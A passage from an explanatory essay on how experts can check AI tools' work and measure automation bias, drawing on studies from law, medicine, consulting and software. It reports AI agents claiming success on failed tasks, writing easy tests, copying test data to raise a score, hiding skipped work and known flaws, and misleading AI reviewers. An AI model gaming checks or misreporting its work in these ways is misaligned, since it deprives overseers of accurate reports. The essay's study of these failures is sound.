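Real checks also miss errors. Suppose the lawyer skims each review for five minutes and catches 40 per cent of the errors. The average time per review falls to 5 + 0.15 × 0.4 × 60 = 8.6 minutes, but 9 per cent of the reviews go out with an error. If each of those later leads to ten hours of work, they add 54 minutes to the average, and skimming becomes slower than working by hand. Skimming takes less time overall than the thorough 20-minute check only if a missed error leads to less than about 227 minutes of work, or just under four hours.

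### When explanations help

Designers have often tried to make checking easier by having the tool explain its answer, so that the expert can spot bad reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

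On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the AI and 82 per cent for people alone. People who also saw an explanation were right 88 per cent of the time. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, people caught somewhat more of the AI's errors when they saw an explanation. Most people could see those errors for themselves, and the researchers suspect that they learned to discount the AI.

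Explanations did reduce overreliance on AI in an experiment with mazes (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*). Participants had to pick the real exit from four, with the help of an AI suggestion that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

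In small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, because they could solve the maze almost as easily as follow the line. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted wrong exits less often when the route was highlighted. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") were laborious to follow and did not help. In one version, the software coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw that version, and a real tool could do the same only if it could detect its own error.

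Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued from results like these that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that it hardly matters whether the explanation accurately describes the AI's reasoning. They compared a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take very long to find but only a moment to confirm. They listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did just as well without the explanation.

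Fok and Weld sorted these experiments after the results were known, so the pattern fits their rule but doesn't test it. They also concede that for most tasks, no explanation would let a user verify the tool's answer quickly. Seeing a route run into a wall, for instance, shows that the route is bad, but not whether another one reaches the same exit. The rule is still useful to a buyer. A lawyer has no way to check "Six months' fees is a common compromise" as it stands, but can take two minutes to check a list of the company's last ten contracts with this kind of supplier, with the agreed limit beside each.

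### Explanations from language models

Language models give fluent explanations for almost all their output. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions and varied what came with the model's answer.

| Shown with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
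| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but most of that reduction disappeared when an explanation accompanied the links. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when it didn't). One such explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

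Later experiments also found that explanations mostly persuade. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. They made no clear difference to how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0 per cent without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them). *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) suggests this is because people trusted a chain of reasoning mainly when they agreed with its conclusion, and then tended to miss its flaws.

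Better models may not solve this. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to give justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the raters were AI models. In a small test with people, 19 students judged answers correctly 84 per cent of the time without a justification and 81 per cent with one. The researchers also followed two small models through training. In one, the stage that teaches a model to write answers people prefer made its errors harder to spot.

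Giving people arguments for and against an answer may work better than giving them a one-sided explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 people answers to science problems too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. A one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 61 to 75 per cent, and the published figures imply that acceptance of wrong ones rose from about 53 to 58 per cent. With arguments for and against, people accepted 68 per cent of the right answers and about 47 per cent of the wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so chance may explain much of the difference, but the result fits Miller's proposal that tools should give evidence for and against a hypothesis.

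### Passages from the source

The source links in Kim and colleagues' experiment reduced overreliance even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly 37 per cent of the time if they had opened a source and 24 per cent if they had not, though people who click may also be more careful in other ways. A designer can remove the need to click by printing the source passage beside the claim.

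Showing the source passage beside a claim helps an expert catch invented terms, but it does little to reveal a term elsewhere that changes the quoted one. Suppose the contract tool writes "the supplier's liability is limited to three months' fees" and prints clause 14 beside it. The lawyer can see in seconds that the two match. But the claim is still partly wrong, because the schedule at the back removes the supplier's liability for lost data altogether. To catch such errors, the lawyer also needs the list of everything the tool did and did not open.

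### Tests the tool cannot see or edit

An automated test takes almost no effort to repeat. But if the tool writes its own tests, it may write easy ones. Greenblatt found that models strongly tended to avoid testing a finished program from end to end, even when he asked them to, and instead favored narrow tests that they were almost sure to pass. A buyer should therefore keep some tests where the tool can't read or change them.

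One developer did this with two freely available models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, which controlled a web browser. The developer set the condition for success in advance, never showed it to the agent, and had a program inspect the page after each run. In 160 runs of four simple tasks, no agent reported that it had failed. The program found that 64 runs had succeeded and that 91 had failed even though the agent reported success. The other five reached their step limit. A third model, tested separately, often logged in correctly, clicked the "Logout" link that showed it was logged in, and then reported success because the page showed a "Login" link.

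Hidden tests miss whatever their author did not think of. They also stop being hidden if the tool can run them repeatedly and see which ones fail, as the agents did when they rebuilt the data table for Ma and colleagues.

### Scoring the same work twice

A buyer can find out how much a tool is tailoring its work to the test by scoring that work twice, once with a measure the tool can influence and once with a measure it cannot. Another developer ran into this problem with a spam filter, a language model whose instructions included a short list of example messages. The filter got about 75 per cent of a test set right, and the developer asked a coding assistant to add about ten new and more varied examples. The assistant copied messages from the test set into the instructions, which raised the score by giving the filter some of the answers.

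The developer then repeated the request 20 times with each of four models.

| Model | Runs in which it copied test messages | Of those, runs in which it said so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 |

In each run, the developer then pointed out that some examples looked identical to test messages and asked for new ones. In five of the 26 runs with copying, the model supplied copied messages again.

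The second score would come from messages that the assistant had never seen. If, for example, the filter's score rose from 75 to 95 per cent on the original test set but only from 75 to 78 per cent on the new messages, three of the 20 points would be real improvement. The developer looked for copying but did not calculate this gap, and the experiment covers one small task. It therefore shows how a visible score can mislead, but not by how much.

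A law firm could apply the method by keeping a few contracts whose problems its lawyers have already agreed on. It would score the tool on the share of clauses it reports as reviewed and on the share of the agreed problems it finds. The second score works only while the contracts stay private. Once a vendor has adjusted the tool to do well on them, the firm needs new ones.

### Machine-checked proofs

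In mathematics, and for some software, a program can check every step of the work. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a reader can trust a thousand-page proof without reading it. The expert only has to check the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which may fill less than a page.

The expert needs to read that page carefully, because the checker cannot verify that it matches what the expert meant. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement. The engineer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. A proof about software may also depend on assumptions, such as that memory never runs out or that another program behaves as its manual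 describes. Little in contract review can be proved this way, because no formal statement captures whether a risk is acceptable to a particular company.

### A second AI as reviewer

When neither a test nor a proof can settle whether work is correct, the easiest way to check it is to have another AI review it. Greenblatt uses AI reviewers and finds that they give a reasonably accurate account of fairly simple work if he tells them not to trust existing descriptions of it. He observed four weaknesses in their reviews of harder work.

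1. A model that starts its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that lead to a milder review.
2. A model's write-up can convince the reviewer that the work succeeded when it did not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place.
3. The reviewer's rating can have surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because attempts that cheat and exaggerate achieve less but look better.
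4. Reviewers miss much more cheating if nobody tells them to look for it and describes what kind to look for.

These are one user's impressions, but an October 2026 experiment supports the second. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to find security flaws in short pieces of code, and gave them notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were false, either listing a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or listing a check as missing when it was there (a false alarm). The models could have disproved either kind by reading the code.

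False assurances did much more harm than false alarms. Compared with true notes about the same operations, they lowered the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not clearly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model set-ups, and sometimes raised it, because a model that went looking for the "missing" check usually found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. It was able to check most of the assurances but had not tried. When the researchers asked it separately to check each claim, it refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms.

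"All schedules checked" is an assurance too, so a reviewer that reads the tool's report before the contract is likely to accept the claims it should doubt. Telling the reviewer to be sceptical may not be enough. Liu and Gao tried an instruction that presented each assurance as a claim to verify. With this instruction, the share of flaws found despite false assurances rose from 64 to 82 per cent on the first set of code and from 38 to 45 per cent on a fresh set. The second rise could be due to chance.

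A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each note with the code, then reviewed the code with the refuted notes marked as contradicted. On 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired code, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54 to 66 per cent. A second model's rate rose from 78 to 84 per cent, which was not a clear gain. Removing the refuted notes helped less than marking them. The notes were artificial and the code came in short, isolated pieces, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

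A firm that wants an AI reviewer should therefore start it independently of the tool that did the work. The reviewer should first get the original instructions, the contract and a list of specific failures to look for, such as leaving schedules unopened. It can then check the tool's claims one by one. A lawyer should still check a sample of what the reviewer passes, since two models may well make the same mistake.

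### What a completion report should contain

Any reviewer, human or AI, works faster from a report that says exactly what to check. Here is a bad one for the forty-page contract:

> I reviewed all the clauses, brought the liability terms into line with company policy, and checked the schedules. The contract is ready to send.

The lawyer can't confirm any of this without opening the contract and starting again. A better report on the same work would begin "This is not ready to send. One schedule is unread, one comparison failed, and one point is unverified", and continue as follows.

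| Requested | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check every schedule | **Not done:** Schedule 4 | The file log shows that the tool opened Schedules 1 to 3 only |
| Compare all clauses with standard wording | **Failed:** clause 22 | A search of the company's standard clauses found no match |
| Confirm that insurance covers clause 19 | **Not verified** | The tool has no access to the insurance policy |
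| Raise the liability limit to twelve months' fees | Done: clause 14 | Old and new wording, side by side |
| Check renewal and termination | Done: no change needed | Clauses 8 and 9 beside the standard wording |

The lawyer now knows to read Schedule 4, which contains the clause on lost data. If that takes eight minutes and the other entries take twelve, the whole check takes 20 minutes instead of an hour.

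Four rules produce a report like this.

1. The software copies the list of requested items from the lawyer's instructions before work starts. A tool that writes its own list at the end can leave off whatever it skipped.
2. Every "done" needs an observed result, such as a log entry, a test output or a quoted passage. Wherever possible, a program, not the model, should record that result.
3. Work that the tool skipped, failed at or could not verify comes first. Greenblatt found that models often mentioned such gaps only in a section on limitations, in words that did not make clear that they had skipped part of the task. They also described missing work as something for the future.
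4. The report has to answer a direct question about known problems. When Greenblatt asked a model to show him part of a set of test questions it had built, it displayed a neat sample and mentioned no fault. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out that the questions gave away part of the answer.

An itemised list can also protect good work from a mistaken reviewer. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents changed their files after 56 to 80 per cent of mistaken complaints, depending on the model, and sometimes broke working code. When they had to record separate claims about the work before replying, the figure fell to between 23 and 50 per cent. One model, tested with valid complaints about unfinished parts, still tried to fix the problem in all 11 cases.

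The format doesn't guarantee that the evidence is relevant. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, "222 tests passed" was true and had been observed, but the library was still incomplete. The expert has to check whether each entry's evidence would have looked different if the work had failed.

### Permission to stop

A tool is more likely to report that it changed nothing if its instructions treat that as an acceptable result. Researchers at ETH Zurich tested this by giving coding agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, did so in 24 per cent of cases. When told to check whether the bug still existed and to change the code only if it did, the model left the code alone in 77 per cent of cases. The figure was only 30 per cent when the instructions told it to reproduce the bug before fixing it but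 didn't mention that it could stop.

The researchers' paper, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), reports the same effect on a different set of 200 tasks. Permission to stop raised the model's success rate from 60.5 to 88.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 65 to 80.5 per cent, without making either noticeably worse at fixing real bugs. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made little difference. The researchers suspect that training consists mostly of tasks that require a change, so models learn to make one. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports a similar test of four models, all of which routinely "fixed" code that was already correct.

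Permission to stop also makes agents more likely to stop while the bug is still there. Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents 150 bugs that an earlier agent had tried and failed to fix. The new instruction raised the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone from 77 to 94 per cent, and for Sonnet 4.6 from 71 to 81 per cent. Few repairs were lost, because even without the instruction both models fixed fewer than one in ten of these bugs. The greater danger is that somebody reads "no change needed" and closes the report while the bug remains. A tool should therefore have to support that conclusion like any other, for example by running the steps that used to trigger the bug and showing the result. It also needs a third option, "partly fixed", with a description of what is left.

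## Measuring how often experts miss the tool's errors

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how many of the tool's errors the reviewer catches and how many of its correct answers the reviewer overturns. A vendor cannot supply those numbers, because they depend on the reviewers as well as the tool. A law firm can measure them with a few hours of its lawyers' time and a set of contracts whose problems it already knows.

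### Two rates of reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure that needs three answers for each case. For example, a lawyer decides alone whether a clause is acceptable, sees the tool's verdict, and then gives a final answer. If the lawyer's first answer matches the tool's, the final answer gives little information about reliance. If they differ, four outcomes are possible.

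| Lawyer's first answer | Tool's answer | Lawyer's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Lawyer accepts good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Lawyer holds firm |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Two rates summarise these outcomes. Relative AI reliance is how often the lawyer switches to the tool's answer when the lawyer's first answer was wrong and the tool's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the lawyer keeps their first answer when it was right and the tool's was wrong.

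Suppose a firm's lawyers judge 200 clauses. In 40 of them, the lawyer's first answer is wrong and the tool's is right, and the lawyer switches to the tool's answer in 28. Relative AI reliance is 28/40, or 0.70. In another 20, the lawyer's first answer is right and the tool's is wrong, and the lawyer keeps the first answer in 11. Relative self-reliance is 11/20, or 0.55. The tool's advice corrects 28 answers and spoils 9, a net gain of 19 correct answers.

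The first answer matters because a lawyer who agrees with a wrong tool may have been misled by it or made the same mistake alone. Some studies cannot distinguish these cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This definition also includes answers from residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

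The two rates are unlikely to both reach 1. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish errors that follow a pattern, which an expert can learn to spot, from random errors, which give no sign. If all of a tool's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow either the expert or the tool, whichever was right more often. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, describes three main approaches and finds little research on whether any of them is valid across different kinds of work.

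### What accuracy and agreement hide

A firm might prefer to measure something simpler, such as the accuracy of the final answers or how often lawyers agree with the tool. Both can be high even when lawyers accept most of the tool's mistakes.

Suppose that on the other 140 clauses, the lawyer and the tool are both right at first on 130 and both wrong on 10, and the lawyer changes none of these answers. Across all the clauses, the lawyer's first answers are then right 75 per cent of the time and the tool's 85 per cent. The table compares this lawyer with two others given the same clauses.

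| Lawyer | Switches to right advice (of 40) | Holds firm against wrong advice (of 20) | Final accuracy | Agreement with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 11 | 84.5% | 88.5% |
| B | 39 | 0 | 84.5% | 99.5% |
| C | 37 | 20 | 93.5% | 88.5% |

Lawyers A and B are equally accurate, but B never rejects a wrong answer from the tool. Lawyer C agrees with the tool as often as A does, but almost only when the tool is right.

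The difference between A and B matters when the tool is used on contracts it handles badly. Suppose the next batch reverses the numbers, with 20 clauses where only the tool is right and 40 where only the lawyer is. At the same rates, A gains 14 right answers and loses 18, a net loss of four compared with not using the tool. B gains 19 or 20 and loses all 40, a net loss of 20 or 21. A firm that had tracked only accuracy would have had no warning of these losses.

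### Building the test

A good tool makes so few mistakes that measuring how often experts miss them takes a large sample. If a tool is wrong about 5 per cent of clauses, and lawyers working alone would have judged three-quarters of those correctly, a firm needs about 530 clauses to find 20 errors that its lawyers would have avoided on their own. Researchers therefore plant errors. These have to be believable, because catching an absurd error doesn't show that an expert would catch a realistic one. In a 2026 experiment with six breast radiologists and 200 examinations, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly moved 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category.

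A law firm could do the same with closed contracts, where a mistake can't harm a client. It should test for both kinds of error that automation bias produces. For errors of commission, it could change the tool's advice on a liability limit from "reject" to "accept". For errors of omission, it could delete the schedule on lost data from the tool's list of clauses.

Twenty cases are enough to flag a possible problem but too few to estimate its rate precisely. If lawyers hold firm in 11 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 74 per cent. With 55 of 100, the range narrows to between 45 and 64 per cent. The range is wider if a few lawyers supply most of the answers, because one unusually trusting person then counts many times.

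Asking for a first answer can also change the result. A lawyer who has already answered "unacceptable" may defend that answer, whereas most tools that make recommendations show them before the lawyer has formed a view. The test may therefore make lawyers look more independent than they are in ordinary work. To avoid this, researchers can randomly assign people to get sound or flawed advice, or have the same people read the same cases with and without the tool, several weeks apart. Several of the studies of professionals use one of these designs.

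### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

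| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging pointed out that the radiologists never rated the images without suggestions. Some of the gap in accuracy may therefore exist because the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder.

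A smaller study included readings without AI and found that experience gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI marked a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. Each group had only three readers, so one stubborn or trusting reader could have changed the result substantially.

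*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used the before-and-after method with people who interpret X-rays. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points. Among students, the drop was 9.6 points, about twice the overall figure.

These studies mostly measure errors of commission, but a July 2026 study from the University of Nottingham measured errors of omission with a commercial AI product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with the AI. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Readers seem to have overlooked cancers they had previously found because the AI had not marked them.

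However, the readers did better on the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39 per cent of them with the AI and 21 per cent without it. Both changes would occur if readers were less willing to call women back for more tests when they used the AI. In one healthy case, for example, the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of 35 per cent or less, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six without the AI to two with it. Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less at the missed cancers when they used the AI, with fixations falling from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. This small change probably explains little of the fall in detection, and readers may have looked at a cancer but judged it differently.

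Language models can mislead doctors too, even those trained to question them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues report a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians received unaltered suggestions, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

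*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one planted error in the case of a woman whose drooping eyelids, worsening weakness and blood antibodies pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case notes. A physician who looked for that test would have had reason to doubt the diagnosis.

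Physicians given unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given flawed suggestions also named the right diagnosis first less often, 76.1 per cent of the time against 90.5 per cent. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the harm was confined to the other three, it was about twice as large in those cases. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of physicians used it. Training did not prevent the harm, but the trial cannot show whether training reduced it, because every physician had taken the course.

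Experts can miss a tool's errors even when the errors follow a pattern, which should make them easier to notice. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A standard AI model with explanations for its predictions raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

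Doctors may also keep following bad advice after seeing how their patients fared. The medical news site Medical Insider (July 2026) describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 physicians, who imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI classified each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond. The physicians decided whether to prescribe the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. They often followed the AI's wrong classifications even though the outcomes contradicted them, and in one experiment they did not notice that the drug had no effect. A single recovery is hard to interpret because some patients recover without treatment.

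Doctors in training are a particular worry because they have less knowledge of their own to check the tool against. Redacción Médica's *El riesgo de 'deskilling' médico* (September 2026) reports a study linking automation bias to poorer diagnosis among resident physicians in Spain, who become more vulnerable to a model's failures when they delegate complex tasks to it.

### Better tools and less effort

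In the best-known experiment outside medicine, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On product-development tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheet looked sufficient, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

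Of the consultants working without GPT-4, 84.5 per cent got the task right, compared with 70 per cent of those who used GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also received a short training in how to use it. The consultants were not told which tasks GPT-4 handled well. A firm that measured reliance only on those tasks would have seen only gains and missed this drop in accuracy.

A better tool can also make people check less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, with AI recommendations of higher or lower quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its recommendations more automatically and were less accurate than recruiters with the worse one. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

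A small drop in reviewers' attention can cancel an improvement in the tool. Suppose a contract tool gets 10 per cent of clauses wrong and its reviewers catch 60 per cent of those errors, leaving 4 per cent of clauses wrong. An update cuts the tool's error rate to 8 per cent, but the reviewers relax and catch only 40 per cent of the errors. The share of clauses left wrong rises to 4.8 per cent. A firm should therefore repeat its test after every major update, even one that clearly improves the tool.

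The work required to reject a suggestion can also affect how many errors people miss. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI. When people had to correct the wrong suggestions they flagged, they engaged less with the task and let more wrong suggestions through. People with favourable attitudes towards AI also missed more errors than sceptics did, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain this.

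Many contract tools have the same imbalance, because a lawyer can accept a proposed clause with one click but has to draft a replacement after rejecting it. A test in which lawyers only tick "right" or "wrong" would leave out that extra work and make their reviewing look better than it is. The firm should test lawyers on the screen they normally use and have them draft a replacement for each clause they reject.

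### When there is no single answer to accept

The two rates suit a recommending tool, which gives one answer at a time. They fit less well when someone works with an agent for hours, asking for a plan, keeping half of it, and pasting in some code after changing a few lines. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, instead estimate how much of the work the person handed over. They record the person's screen and keystrokes, divide the session into steps, and have a language model estimate how many steps the same work would have taken by hand. If that number is m and the person took n steps, then

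**offloading score = (m − n) / m**

A developer who took 11 steps over work that would otherwise have taken 20 scores 9/20, or 0.45.

To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues gave 40 experienced freelance developers a programming task with a time limit of either one or four hours. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure. The score fit that finding, averaging 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit. The developers' own ratings of their mental effort were almost identical in the two groups. Developers under more time pressure kept a higher share of AI-written code, but the difference was not clear.

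The score measures how much someone delegated to the tool, so a high score doesn't by itself show overreliance. Developers who delegated more generally answered fewer questions correctly about how their own program worked, but some with fairly high scores understood their program well because they had used the tool to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. A firm needs a second measure, such as those questions or a count of missed errors, to tell whether someone delegated too much.

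People's on-screen behavior also gives some clues to whether they are missing errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in a chatbot's answers and logged every click and keystroke of 77 people, most of them students. The tasks were a quiz, a summary of an article and a travel plan. People who let more of the false information through tended to skip the instructions, copy whole sections and return repeatedly to the chatbot's answer. Those who let less through read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. Some of the over-reliant users did hesitate and ask follow-up questions, but then accepted the false answer anyway. A firm that counts questions to the chatbot as evidence of checking would therefore overestimate how well these users catch errors.

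### Why experts' impressions are not enough

A trial by METR suggests that experts may not know how well the tool serves them, so asking them may not be a reliable substitute for measuring it, though it would be much easier. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had contributed to for about five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models.

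Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI (interval 2 to 39 per cent).

METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), found signs that the slowdown had disappeared. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included no change. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial left out some of the tasks on which AI helped most.

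The original slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the tools of late 2026, but the developers' misjudgement is still instructive. They knew their projects thoroughly and were judging something a clock can measure, yet they were about 40 percentage points out on how AI had changed their speed. A missed error is much harder to perceive, because the person who missed it has no memory of it. Experts who misjudged their own speed by that much are unlikely to reliably estimate how many errors they missed.

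### When experts reject good advice

In some experiments, underreliance is more common than overreliance, though overreliance gets most of the attention. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who saw the AI's answer without an explanation switched to it in only 29.6 per cent of the cases where they were first wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 71.9 per cent of the cases where they were first right and it was wrong.

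The experiment's design hid how much harm this did. The AI judged 86 per cent of reviews correctly, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong. Participants' accuracy therefore fell from 55.5 per cent to 53.9 per cent after they saw the advice, which makes their distrust look sensible. One way to estimate the harm is to imagine them judging 1,000 ordinary reviews, with the same two rates and an AI that is right 86 per cent of the time, whether or not the participants are right.

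1. They would first be wrong about 445 reviews. The AI would be right about 383 of those, and they would switch in 113.
2. They would first be right about 555. The AI would be wrong about 78 of those, and they would give up their right answer in 22.
3. They would end with 555 + 113 − 22 = 646 right answers, far fewer than the AI's 860.

They would have lost 270 right answers by distrusting the AI and 22 by trusting it. Real users might trust an AI more after seeing that it was usually right, but they may still trust it too little. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Someone who thinks the tool has a 90 per cent chance of success should bid up to 45 cents.

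| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid justified by that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People undervalued the best tool most. Their bids fell by only 6 cents as its value fell by 20 cents. Some caution was reasonable, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and might have doubted they could.

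Experts also undervalue good advice, as the radiologists in the MIT experiment did. In a study by Goh and colleagues, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. The researchers suggested that the physicians had written poor questions, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they tested none of these explanations. In 2024, five radiology societies warned about both automation bias and its opposite, "algorithmic aversion", in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

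Whether people more often reject right advice or accept wrong advice depends partly on the task. Unlike the people judging hotel reviews, participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* accepted most of the right advice and overrode only about 40 per cent of the wrong advice. The more common error is not always the more expensive one, so a firm should report the two rates separately and assign its own cost to each.

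### How far laboratory results apply

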